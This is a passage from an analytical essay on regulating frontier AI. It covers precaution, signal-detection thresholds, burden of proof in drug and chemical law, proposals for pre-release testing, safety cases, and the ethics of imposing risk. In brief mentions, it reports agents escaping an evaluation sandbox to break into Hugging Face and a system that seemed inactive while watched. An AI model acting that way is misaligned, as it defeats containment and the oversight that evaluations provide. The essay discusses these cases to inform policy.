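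The ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damaged the ozone layer, involved such trade-offs. Kaivanto describes how manufacturers replaced CFCs with chemicals that did little or no damage to the ozone layer. Some of these substitutes proved toxic to laboratory animals. Substitutes could also cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries, and they might add to global warming. The phase-out may well have been right anyway, but a rule that forbids any activity with a threat of harm would have forbidden both CFCs and their substitutes.

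Defenders of precaution have offered several replies, and Steel rejects most of them. One reply is to ignore any harm if the evidence for it falls below a fixed standard. This rules out far-fetched threats, but the contradiction returns whenever the evidence that the precaution itself would cause harm also meets the standard.

The philosopher Per Sandin answers that a measure is precautionary only with respect to a particular danger. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, even if they increase antibiotic resistance. Steel sees no good reason to ignore resistance when deciding whether to prescribe the drugs. Similarly, a regulator who delays a medical AI model to prevent misuse still has to consider the patients it could help.

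Some philosophers argue instead that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to do good. On this view, the stronger duty applies to both companies and governments. A company that releases a dangerous model causes harm, while one that withholds a useful model only fails to help, which might favour regulation. But a government that forbids release is also acting, so if its ban harms people, the stronger duty counts against the ban.

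Steel develops the idea that precautions should be proportionate to the risk. His consistency requirement has a regulator specify how serious a harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what the remedy is. The same standard then applies to the remedy, which can't be justified if there is that much evidence that it would itself cause harm that serious. If several remedies pass, Steel prefers the cheapest.

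Suppose the standard is that society should stop any activity with a scientifically credible path to human extinction. This may rule out advanced AI. It could also rule out a permanent worldwide ban on AI, if the ban drove development into secret military programmes or left people without defences against an engineered pandemic. Anyone who finds those paths as credible as loss of control of AI can't use this standard to support the ban. The standard is much less likely to rule out a requirement to test models for three months before release, because it is hard to see how that could lead to extinction.

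This is the best of the replies. It allows expensive precautions and rules out only those that would fail the test used to justify them. But it doesn't settle how cautious to be. A regulator who demands strong evidence of danger and one who acts on a plausible mechanism can both be consistent, and they may reach opposite decisions about the same model.

### Kaivanto's signal-detection model

Kaivanto sets aside the strong versions of the precautionary principle and uses signal detection theory, a mathematical method for making decisions from unreliable signals, to work out when the weak version justifies acting at once instead of waiting for more evidence.

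A regulator tests a new technology and obtains a score. Dangerous technologies tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap. The regulator intervenes, for example by blocking the technology, if the score exceeds some threshold. A low threshold means blocking many harmless technologies, and a high one means allowing many dangerous ones. The best threshold depends on the ratio of the expected costs of these two errors:

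*R* = (chance the technology is harmless × loss from blocking a harmless technology) ÷ (chance it is dangerous × loss from allowing a dangerous one).

Each cost is the extra loss compared with making the right decision. Suppose harmless technologies score 0 on average and dangerous ones score *d*, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is then

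threshold = (ln *R*) ÷ *d* + *d* ÷ 2.

If allowing a dangerous technology would be far worse than blocking a harmless one, *R* is small and the threshold is low. In the red zone, the threshold is so low that practically any score would exceed it. Further testing of the same quality can't change the decision, so the regulator should block the technology without waiting for it. In the green zone, the threshold is so high that practically no score would exceed it, and the regulator should allow the technology. In the amber zone between them, the evidence could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor.

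The boundaries depend on the quality of the test and on the chance of a surprising result that the regulator will tolerate. With *d* = 1 and a tolerance of 1%, the red zone covers values of *R* below about 0.06, and the green zone covers those above about 17.

In a hypothetical case, a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and blocking it would cost $100 billion if it is harmless.

| Cost of allowing the model if it is dangerous | *R* | Threshold | Harmless models blocked | Dangerous models blocked | Zone |
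|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 18 | 3.4 | 0.03% | 0.8% | Green |
| $1.5 trillion | 0.6 | 0.0 | 50% | 84% | Amber |
| $20 trillion | 0.045 | −2.6 | 99.5% | 99.98% | Red |

In the last row, the regulator would block nearly every model whatever the test found. With a better test, where *d* is 3 instead of 1, the $20 trillion case moves into the amber zone, and the regulator blocks only 32% of harmless models while still catching 99.4% of dangerous ones. Companies that dislike precautionary regulation therefore have a good reason to pay for better safety tests.

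If the test is worthless (*d* = 0), the amber zone disappears, leaving red for any *R* below 1 and green for any *R* above 1. Kaivanto suggests this helps explain why AI policy is so polarised. People who don't trust the science act as if the tests were worthless, so a slight disagreement about the costs is enough to put them on opposite sides.

Falling in the red zone doesn't automatically justify a ban. A ban and a reporting duty have different costs, so the regulator has to calculate *R* separately for each measure and include any new dangers the measure creates. Any measure that qualifies must then pass a cost-benefit test. This sensibly answers the paralysis objection, because the harms of regulating and of not regulating enter the same calculation.

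But the model requires a probability of catastrophe, which is missing for AI. If the chance of danger in the $20 trillion case is 1 in 10,000 instead of 10%, *R* rises to 50 and the case moves from the red zone to the green. The model also requires finite costs. Someone who thinks no benefit could justify a risk of extinction will reach the red zone at any probability above zero, and Kaivanto's method offers no way to reach a compromise with them.

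### Why a sandbox may not suit a general-purpose model

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product on a limited scale, usually for about six months, under a regulator's supervision. Britain's financial regulator popularised the idea in 2016. In Kaivanto's model, the limits on time and scale reduce the damage from a mistaken approval, and so keep the product in the amber zone while the regulator learns about it. Britain's medicines regulator runs a sandbox called AI Airlock for AI medical devices intended for the National Health Service. Doctors there know what each device is for and can list the ways it might harm a patient.

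Nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose model. Its users may be careless or malicious, combine it with other tools, or find uses that neither the developer nor the regulator has thought of. Copies can spread across borders. The regulator can't identify all the possible measures and the costs of each error, so it can't calculate *R*. Kaivanto concludes that putting these models in sandboxes would be an over-reach, unless someone finds a different theory to support it.

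That conclusion does not apply to specific applications. A hospital could still test a diagnostic tool built on a general-purpose model in the usual way. Limited releases can also still be useful, because a release to a thousand users exposes fewer people than a release to a billion. Sandboxes raise a more serious doubt, because they limit the damage only if the model stays inside. During an evaluation, agents got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face.

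### The innovation principle and Howell's objection

Since 2013, a European industry group has promoted an "innovation principle" as a complement to precaution. Under its mild form, European Union institutions should assess and address how any proposed rule would affect innovation. Some critics see the innovation principle as an attempt by corporate lobbyists to neutralise the precautionary principle. Kaivanto thinks the mild form is compatible with weak precaution, because both require regulators to consider what is lost by blocking something harmless.

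The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued in 2019 that speculative concerns should not hold back AI's concrete benefits. It drew on Adam Thierer's idea of "permissionless innovation", under which people may try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm, and society deals with any problems later. This approach is reasonable for a photo-editing app but not for a technology that could cause irreparable harm. Many of the largest benefits that people expect from frontier AI, such as cures for most diseases, are speculative too, because they have not happened yet.

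Bronwyn Howell studies technology regulation at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). In AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), Howell argues that European AI law takes its methods from product safety, where officials classify products by their expected risk and require tests before sale. Howell thinks these methods suited older AI systems built to analyse large sets of data but don't suit generative models such as the ones behind ChatGPT.

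*Regulating AI*, an interview (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), contrasts general-purpose models with medicines. A drug company knows who will take a new drug and can test for a safe dose, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know all its abilities or control what other companies build with it. Precautions may then stop useful applications, guard against harms that would never have happened, and give the public a false sense of safety. Howell's example is the old rule that a man with a flag had to walk in front of a car. The rule came from experience with runaway horses, although cars were easier to control, and it taught pedestrians to watch the flag instead of the car.

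Howell prefers rules for particular uses, combined with compensation for people who are harmed, as AEI's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* also recommends. The case for this approach is strong for faulty medical advice or a biased hiring tool, because officials can see the harm, courts can award damages, and lawmakers can correct a bad rule.

It is much weaker for the harms that supporters and opponents of hard limits disagree about. Howell notes that Stanford researchers counted only 123 AI incidents in 2023, a tiny fraction of all uses, but a low rate of ordinary incidents is little evidence about the chance of a single catastrophe. Not knowing what a model can do is also a poor reason to assume that its worst harms will be small enough to compensate. At $10 million per statistical life, an attack that killed 100 million people would cause $1,000 trillion in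 damages, which is several times the world's yearly output and more than any developer could pay.

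## Who must prove safety: drugs, chemicals and AI models

If no developer could pay for the damage from an AI catastrophe, decisions made before a model's release matter a great deal. Governments have long made such decisions about drugs and chemicals. The United States keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective, but for forty years most chemicals there stayed on sale until the government had shown that they were dangerous.

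### Burden of proof and standard of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence has to be. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil cases, the plaintiff carries it but only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

When evidence is scarce, who bears the burden of proof often matters more than the evidence. Suppose that 10 of 100 new chemicals are dangerous, and tests prove that 30 are safe and 3 are dangerous, leaving 67 in doubt. If makers must prove safety, all 67 stay off the market, including 60 harmless ones, but if the regulator must prove danger, all 67 go on sale, including 7 dangerous ones.

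The burden of proof also affects how much safety evidence exists. Companies have a reason to pay for tests if they can't sell a product without safety data, but they have a reason not to look for dangers if they can sell until somebody finds one.

No drug could meet the strictest version of the precautionary principle, which demands proof of no harm. The political scientist Seidman points out in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that even aspirin causes stomach bleeding in normal use. For food additives, however, Congress adopted something close to an absolute rule against those that cause cancer, in the Delaney Clause of 1958.

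### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

In 1937 an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed over 100 Americans. The next year Congress required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But the default still favoured the company, because an application took effect after 60 days unless the agency intervened (FDA, *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*).

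In September 1960, William S. Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The drug, a sedative, was soon on the market in over 40 countries. Under the law at the time, Merrell could have started selling it if the FDA had not acted on the application within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the FDA, thought the clinical evidence was too thin and refused to approve the drug, despite intense pressure from the company. About a year later, researchers abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which were eventually found in thousands of babies.

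The 1938 law kept thalidomide out of pharmacies, but patients still received it because the law exempted drugs under investigation. Merrell had distributed over 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 people. At least 624 of those patients were pregnant, and doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Seidman counts ten deformed babies whose mothers took tablets from American sources. The FDA identified 17 American cases in all.

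The near disaster helped pass a pending bill, according to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. The 1962 amendments reversed the default, so that no new drug could go on sale until the FDA approved it. Companies also had to submit their plans before testing a drug on people and, with some exceptions, get the subjects' consent. The best-known change, which had little to do with thalidomide, required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe.

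### What the stricter rule cost

The economist Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, argued that the 1962 law did patients more harm than good. New chemical entities, which are drugs whose active compound had never been sold before, fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To estimate how many there would have been without the law, Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948–62 that predicted new drugs from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. The equation predicted about 41 a year after 1962, and Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall to the law.

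The law saved patients roughly $100 million a year that they would have wasted on ineffective drugs. But it cost them $300 million to $400 million a year through fewer drugs and less information, and another $50 million through weaker competition. Peltzman compared the net loss to a 5% to 10% tax on all drug purchases.

The word "entire" is the weak point, because Peltzman's equation has no term for anything else that changed in the early 1960s. Companies may have run out of easy discoveries, and the thalidomide scandal alone could have made doctors and manufacturers more cautious. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, used Britain as a comparison because British companies faced the same science and scandal but didn't have to prove that drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell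 about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain.

Grabowski and colleagues found that regulation roughly doubled the average cost of an American drug, which accounts for more than a third of the total increase. They chose assumptions that would understate the law's effect, such as that the whole British decline would have happened anyway. So the law probably slowed innovation considerably, though less than Peltzman claimed.

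The value of the missing drugs is harder to estimate. Peltzman's expert sources rated fewer than 10% of new drugs as ineffective, both before and after 1962. The FDA, which had almost finished a much longer review by 1984, judged that about a third of the new drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 didn't work. The agency was not neutral about its own powers, but it had used outside panels of experts, and if it was even roughly right, Peltzman undervalued the law's main benefit. The 1973 article also left out safety. Peltzman tried to include it elsewhere by comparing occasional disasters like thalidomide with delays to major advances, a comparison Seidman calls highly speculative.

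A regulator that must approve every product also faces more pressure over harmful products it approves than over useful ones it blocks. An FDA commissioner complained in the 1970s that Congress had held countless hearings on drugs the agency had approved and none on its failure to approve one. Victims of a bad drug can testify, but patients who die for lack of a drug that nobody developed don't know that it could have saved them. From 1968 to 1972 the FDA approved no new heart drugs, and its own staff traced this to one official who distrusted the companies and thought there were enough drugs already. Officials with the power to refuse AI models would probably be inclined to delay too, at least until a powerful company or ministry complained.

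### How much error to tolerate

A standard drug trial has a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that doesn't work and about a 20% chance of failing one that does. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, trace these numbers to quality control in manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product doesn't kill anybody. They propose setting the error rate separately for each disease. Their method weighs each kind of mistake by its harm, using data on how much death and disability the disease causes, and then finds the trial design with the lowest expected harm to present and future patients.

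*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), the published version, covers 25 of the most lethal diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which had no existing therapy in the analysis, the best limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug is 23.9% to 27.8%, about ten times the usual limit. For prostate cancer the best limit is 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual one is too lax. The earlier version gave 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver.

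Kaivanto's threshold formula from the previous section shows what the usual limit implies. For a trial of the standard size, the lowest-cost error rates depend on how the expected costs of the two mistakes compare:

| Expected cost of approving a useless drug, relative to rejecting a good one | Useless drugs approved | Good drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 times as high | 2.5% | 20% |
| Equal | 8% | 8% |
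| One-fifth as high | 20% | 2% |

The standard trial is therefore right only if approving a useless drug is almost five times as harmful as rejecting a good one, after allowing for how likely each kind of drug is. That ratio may be sensible for a mild illness with good treatments, but someone with advanced pancreatic cancer would consider rejecting a good drug the worse mistake. A later model described by UCLA Anderson Review adjusts the limit using 14 features of the disease, including what other treatments are available.

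The same reasoning would let an AI regulator demand stronger evidence about bioweapons than about faulty code. It is harder to apply to a risk to everyone's life. The patient with pancreatic cancer takes the risk, gets the benefit and can refuse. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery, with all of humanity as the patient, but most of the people exposed would be healthy, and nobody would have asked for their consent.

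### Asbestos and the 1976 chemicals law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the burden of proof on the regulator. About 62,000 chemicals already in use could stay on the market without review. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before it made a new chemical, but it didn't have to test the chemical first, and it could go ahead if the agency did nothing. To order tests, the EPA had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that companies made it in large quantities and human exposure to it was substantial. The first finding was hard to make without tests. To restrict a chemical, the agency had to show an unreasonable risk and choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately.

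Asbestos should have been easy to regulate, since decades of research had linked it to cancer. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA ordered a phased ban on almost all asbestos products. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban.

The court decided the case on the EPA's justification for the ban, not on whether asbestos causes cancer. The EPA had compared a ban with little more than doing nothing, but the law required it to start with the mildest measure and show that each was inadequate before considering a stricter one. It had not properly considered the dangers of substitutes, for example in car brakes. It had calculated benefits only up to 2000 and relied on unquantified later benefits to help justify the cost. By the agency's own figures, the ban on asbestos pipe would save about three lives, at a cost of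 $43 million to $76 million each.

Several of these are fair complaints about a cost-benefit analysis. The ruling was so damaging because the EPA also bore the burden of proof, so any gap in its analysis of a product left that product on sale. The EPA did not use the same power to ban another chemical until 2019.

By then Congress had removed the "least burdensome" test in its 2016 amendments to the law. The EPA now has to decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering cost. It considers cost only afterwards, when choosing how to remove the risk. The amendments also made it easier for the EPA to order tests, and a company can't start making a new chemical until the agency has reached a finding on it. For chemicals already on the market, the agency still carries the burden of proof.

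In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos companies still imported, and gave some factories up to 12 years to adapt. Opponents challenged this ban in the same appeals court. In June 2025 the agency said it would reconsider the ban, but a month later it decided not to.

The 33 years between the ruling and the second ban did less harm than one might expect. American consumption of asbestos had already fallen from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year, partly because victims sued and buyers looked for alternatives. Lawsuits could partly substitute for regulation because asbestos kills people one at a time, over decades, and survivors can go to court. If a regulator loses the argument about a catastrophic AI model, lawsuits might not make up for the missing regulation.

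### "No data, no market"

The European Union had banned nearly all uses of asbestos by 2005. Two years later its general law on chemicals, known as REACH, took effect under the principle "no data, no market". Any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data, with more data required for larger volumes. Chemicals already on the market had to meet the same rule by 2018. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances.

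In 2003 the European Commission expected direct costs to industry of €2.3 billion over 11 years, against possible health benefits of around €50 billion over 30 years. Evaluators working for the Commission later estimated that the first registration deadline, in 2010, had alone cost about €2.1 billion. The €50 billion figure illustrated what the law might achieve, and nobody has been able to confirm it. The evidence for particular restrictions is better. The European Chemicals Agency put the benefits of those proposed between 2016 and 2020 at about €2.1 billion a year, roughly four times their cost.

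In 2018 two German government agencies reported that about a third of the files they had checked on the highest-volume chemicals lacked required information, even though the chemicals were on sale. Requiring companies to submit files doesn't ensure that the files are complete, so someone still has to check them.

REACH also separates the duty to produce evidence (the burden of production) from the duty to prove the case (the burden of persuasion). Companies have to produce the evidence, but for most restrictions public authorities still have to show that the risk is unacceptable. Companies need permission for each use only if the substance is on a short list of especially dangerous ones. Proposals for AI often assign the two burdens to different parties.

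### Amodei's proposal for aviation-style testing

In June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models should be tested and audited as aircraft are, and that the government should be able to block or reverse a release that doesn't meet high safety standards. Tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Amodei had earlier supported only transparency laws because he thought nobody yet knew enough about the risks to write good rules. He now thinks the evidence justifies binding rules.

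Before a new type of airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to show the Federal Aviation Administration that the design meets its standards and obtain a certificate. The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is less strict. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. They would test their own models, publish the results and a risk report every six months, and have an independent evaluator review that report in public.

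Anthropic offers lawmakers a range of enforcement options. In one, an agency could fine a developer or stop further releases if the reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Lawmakers could also bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, require it to go to court for any remedy, or both.

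Suppose a qualified evaluator with full access concludes that nobody can tell whether a model would escape human control. Under those limits, the release would go ahead because none of the listed violations has clearly occurred. An aircraft maker whose tests were that inconclusive wouldn't get a certificate. The developer has the burden of production and the government has the burden of persuasion, which is closer to REACH than to aviation or the 1962 drug law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, is closer to the drug law. OpenAI's proposal of the same month is weaker than either because, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its evaluator could not block a release.

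One reason for the milder version is that a government that can refuse a licence without evidence of danger can also punish a company it dislikes, and Amodei asks for protection against that. Another is that the strictest state bills on AI have failed, while those that match what companies already do have become law, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Anthropic also has an interest in the details. It filed a draft for a stock-market listing that month, The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports. Costly approval tends to favour companies that can already afford it, though the thresholds would exempt most small companies.

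### Safety cases

A developer that carried the burden of persuasion would usually be expected to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and Britain has since applied it to railways, oil rigs and military aircraft. The regulator sets the goal and the company has to explain how it will meet that goal, which suits a technology that changes faster than anyone can write detailed standards.

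In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) sketch a safety case for a frontier model. The top claim, that the system does not lead to a catastrophe, is supported by claims about particular hazards, such as help with biological weapons or a model that hides its real goals. Each claim needs arguments and evidence from every stage of development and deployment. For biological weapons, that could mean showing what the developer removed from the training data, how it trained the model to refuse, and how it watches for misuse after release.

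Most published safety cases for AI don't go that far. Feakins and colleagues complain that these cases concentrate on the moment of deployment, and that their argument is in effect that a model is safe because its developer couldn't find anything wrong with it. Engineers certify an aircraft on a long record of design decisions, and flight tests without a crash are only one part of that record.

Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. An AI developer under commercial pressure could easily make the same assumption, and a regulator with fewer experts than the developer would struggle to notice.

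The method also leaves open how safe is safe enough. British practice is to reduce a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth, which is cost-benefit analysis weighted towards safety. Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of extinction seems to make the severity infinite, and the calculation then fails in much the way Weitzman described.

### How far the drug analogy holds

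A drug trial works because researchers can give the drug to some patients and a placebo to others, then count how many in each group get better. Nobody can test the risk of a catastrophe this way. Showing with 95% confidence that each release of a frontier model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe would take about 30,000 comparable releases without one, and there will never be that many.

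Evaluators therefore measure something else, such as whether a model can help a novice with laboratory work or break out of a test network. Drug regulators also use indirect measures when they approve a medicine because it lowers blood pressure and infer that it will prevent strokes, but they can later check whether it does. Unlike a drug, an AI system can also change its behavior when it is being tested. The one in Tokson's example learned to seem inactive when researchers were watching. Tests provide strong evidence of danger when they find a dangerous ability, but much weaker evidence of safety when they don't. A regulator who insists on proof of safety may therefore be asking for something no developer can supply yet. With present methods, a strict burden of persuasion comes close to a ban on the most capable models, and people who would welcome that should defend it as a ban.

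A drug also keeps its formula, while developers update their models and customers retrain them or connect them to new tools. Anthropic would require a new public assessment when a developer releases a model that is materially more capable, or has materially weaker safeguards, than its earlier ones. This rule depends heavily on how "materially" is defined, and it does not cover changes that customers make. Drug law has a milder form of this problem, since doctors can prescribe an approved drug for uses the FDA never considered. The pharmacologist William Wardell wanted drug regulators to rely less on a single yes-or-no decision and more on monitoring after sale. This is good advice for models that the developer can still withdraw, which excludes open-weight models.

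The largest gap concerns danger before any sale, because a model, unlike a drug in a warehouse, can do damage while only its developer is using it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were under evaluation at the time, so approval before release would have come too late to stop them. Automated AI research, one of Amodei's four risks, happens mostly inside the companies. Anthropic proposes that developers discuss internal use in their six-monthly risk reports, but its proposal would not require outside review of a model before staff use it.

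Thalidomide is a useful precedent for AI because it harmed Americans during testing, under an exemption that almost nobody supervised. Congress responded by making companies submit their plans before the first human trial as well as before the first sale. The equivalent for AI would be to make companies satisfy a regulator before they give a new model internet access or use it to build its successor.

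## Rights against being put at risk

Merrell plainly wronged the families whose babies thalidomide deformed. Most of the pregnant women who unknowingly took its experimental tablets escaped that outcome, and whether the company wronged them too is less clear. If it did, people have a right not to be put at certain risks, and a regulator could enforce that right even when a product's expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Many critics of AI companies believe in such a right, but philosophers have struggled to state it without forbidding ordinary activities.

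### Why the total might not matter

Suppose a doctor can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache. If each person would pay $1 to avoid the headache, then preventing 15 million headaches is worth more than the $14.2 million that the Department of Transportation puts on a statistical life. Under a crude cost-benefit analysis, the doctor should let Ann die. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, notes that many people think the doctor should save her regardless of the number of headaches.

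The usual explanation is that nobody suffers 15 million headaches; each person has one, while Ann loses her life. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described rights as "side constraints", which limit what anyone may do to achieve a goal, however good. For example, a company may not kill one person to develop a vaccine that will save a thousand.

AI companies rarely face that choice, because they release a model without knowing whether it will kill anyone. The question is therefore whether the constraint covers risks as well as harms.

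### A gun that doesn't fire

The philosopher Judith Thomson asked what is wrong with imposing a "pure" risk, one that never leads to harm. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette with a sleeping neighbour, but the chamber is empty and the neighbour never finds out. As Smith points out in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, a bystander could have used force to prevent this, and a court could punish it severely. The neighbour suffered no harm, so the obvious explanation is that the neighbour had a right not to face the risk.

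But Thomson also described a case in which someone turns on a stove and accidentally causes a neighbour's death. She thought the person was permitted to turn on the stove but ought not to have caused the death. On this view, whether the person did wrong depends on luck. A regulator can't use that standard to decide about a model in advance, because nobody knows yet whether the model will cause harm.

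McCarthy reports in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* that Nozick thought risk posed "serious" problems for theories of natural rights and found it "difficult to see" a solution. We ordinarily judge a dangerous act by both the size and the probability of the possible harm. McKerlie (1986) argues in *Rights and Risk* that a moral view based on rights can't do this satisfactorily.

### If every risk violates a right, nobody may drive

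In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers someone who believes that an act is wrong whatever its benefits, but isn't sure whether a particular action counts as that act. There are three possible rules:

- Forbid the action if there is any chance that it counts. Almost everything carries some chance of killing somebody, so this forbids driving, cooking and most medicine.
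- Forbid it only if it certainly counts. No release of an AI model is certain to kill anyone, so the prohibition would never apply.
- Forbid it if the probability exceeds some threshold.

A right against being put at risk is workable only if it applies above some threshold of probability, but the choice of threshold needs a justification. About 1 in 8,000 Americans dies on the roads each year, so a limit of one in a million a year would forbid driving. A limit loose enough to allow driving would also let a company expose everyone in the country to the same risk, unless something besides the probability matters, such as whether people chose the risk or benefit from it.

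Thresholds also produce a paradox, which the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised in 2006. A skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) explains that nobody knows whether the skier is acting on purpose. Suppose a rule lets us shoot if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 10%. Now imagine two such skiers, each threatening a separate group and each with an 8% chance of being innocent. The rule permits each shooting on its own but forbids the two together, because together they carry a 15% chance of killing an innocent person.

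The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other threats. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying such a figure to each new model. At 2% per release, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 releases.

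A regulator can avoid this by limiting the total risk that each person faces from all companies together. But then whether one company may release a model depends on how much of the allowed risk its competitors have already used. A right not to face more than a certain risk doesn't determine how to divide the allowed risk among the companies.

Another response is to forbid only intentional harm, on the grounds that people generally know what they intend. Huemer reports that Jackson and Smith doubt anyone can be completely certain even of their own intentions. A bigger drawback for AI is that no developer intends to cause an extinction, so the rule would permit reckless releases as well as careful ones.

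### Judging a risk beforehand or afterwards

Contractualism is a moral theory that tries to settle such questions without adding up different people's losses. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. In practice, this means comparing the strongest individual complaint against each option and choosing the option for which that complaint is weakest.

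It matters a great deal whether we assess the complaints before or after we know who is harmed. Rüger explains this with a case from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of the child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others.
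- Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children healthy but is certain to fail for 1,000 children whom the doctors can identify.

On an *ex post* view, the choice depends on who is harmed in the end. About 1,000 children will die under Vaccine 2, and each has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so this view implies that we should choose Vaccine 1.

Frick defends an *ex ante* view, which judges a policy by each person's prospects beforehand. If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, Vaccine 1 gives every child 8 and Vaccine 2 gives every child an expected 9.99. Someone who cared only about one child would choose Vaccine 2, whichever of the million children it was. Frick would still reject Vaccine 3, since it offers nothing to the 1,000 identified children.

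Rüger objects that the *ex ante* view gives too much weight to whether we know who the victims would be. Suppose a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. We must let him either kill the hostage in the weak box or slightly injure the other 25, reducing their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism requires us to protect Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected well-being of 9.62 under the killing and 9.52 under the injuries, so the *ex ante* view favours the killing, though it is hard to believe that Zeta's life should depend on whether the glass is transparent.

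### A one-in-a-million risk to everyone

Suppose all eight billion people use an AI medical adviser that gives each of them an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake. About 8,000 people will die. On the *ex ante* view, each person has only a weak complaint. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, each person's risk is equivalent to a $10 loss, and any benefit worth more than $10 to each user would justify it.

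The *ex post* view is stricter because somebody will almost certainly die. The convenience of the other users can't outweigh that person's complaint, although saving other people's lives might. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) describes a problem case for this view, in which vaccinating 100 million children against a serious but non-fatal disease exposes each child to a one-in-a-million risk of death. The *ex post* view appears to forbid the vaccine, even though the vaccine improves every child's prospects. Francis finds this objection persuasive but not decisive.

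Suppose instead that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone at once. The expected number of deaths is still 8,000, and each person's prospects are the same as before, so the *ex ante* view gives the same answer. But the *ex post* view becomes much more lenient, because almost certainly nobody will die. Curran (2025) argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that in such cases we should discount every complaint by the improbability of the catastrophe.

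| Risk to eight billion people | Expected deaths | Strongest complaint, *ex ante* | Strongest complaint, *ex post* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million for each, independently | 8,000 | A millionth of a complaint against certain death | Almost a full complaint |
| One in a million that all die together | 8,000 | A millionth | A millionth |
| 10% that all die together | 800 million | A tenth | A tenth |

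This is a strange result for a theory meant to protect individuals. A company could weaken the *ex post* objection to its product by arranging for all the deaths to happen at once. But if we don't discount the complaints, any chance of extinction counts as much as a certain death, and the theory again forbids almost everything.

In Curran's own example, a philanthropist can either save ten patients from certain death or fund AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk to a country of 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, but Curran argues that both views favour the patients. A company that creates a risk may have stricter duties than a philanthropist who declines to reduce one, so the example doesn't show that a company may impose such a risk. The result also depends on the reduction being tiny. If a regulation would cut the chance of extinction from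 10% to 5%, everyone alive would have a substantial complaint against a government that refused to adopt it.

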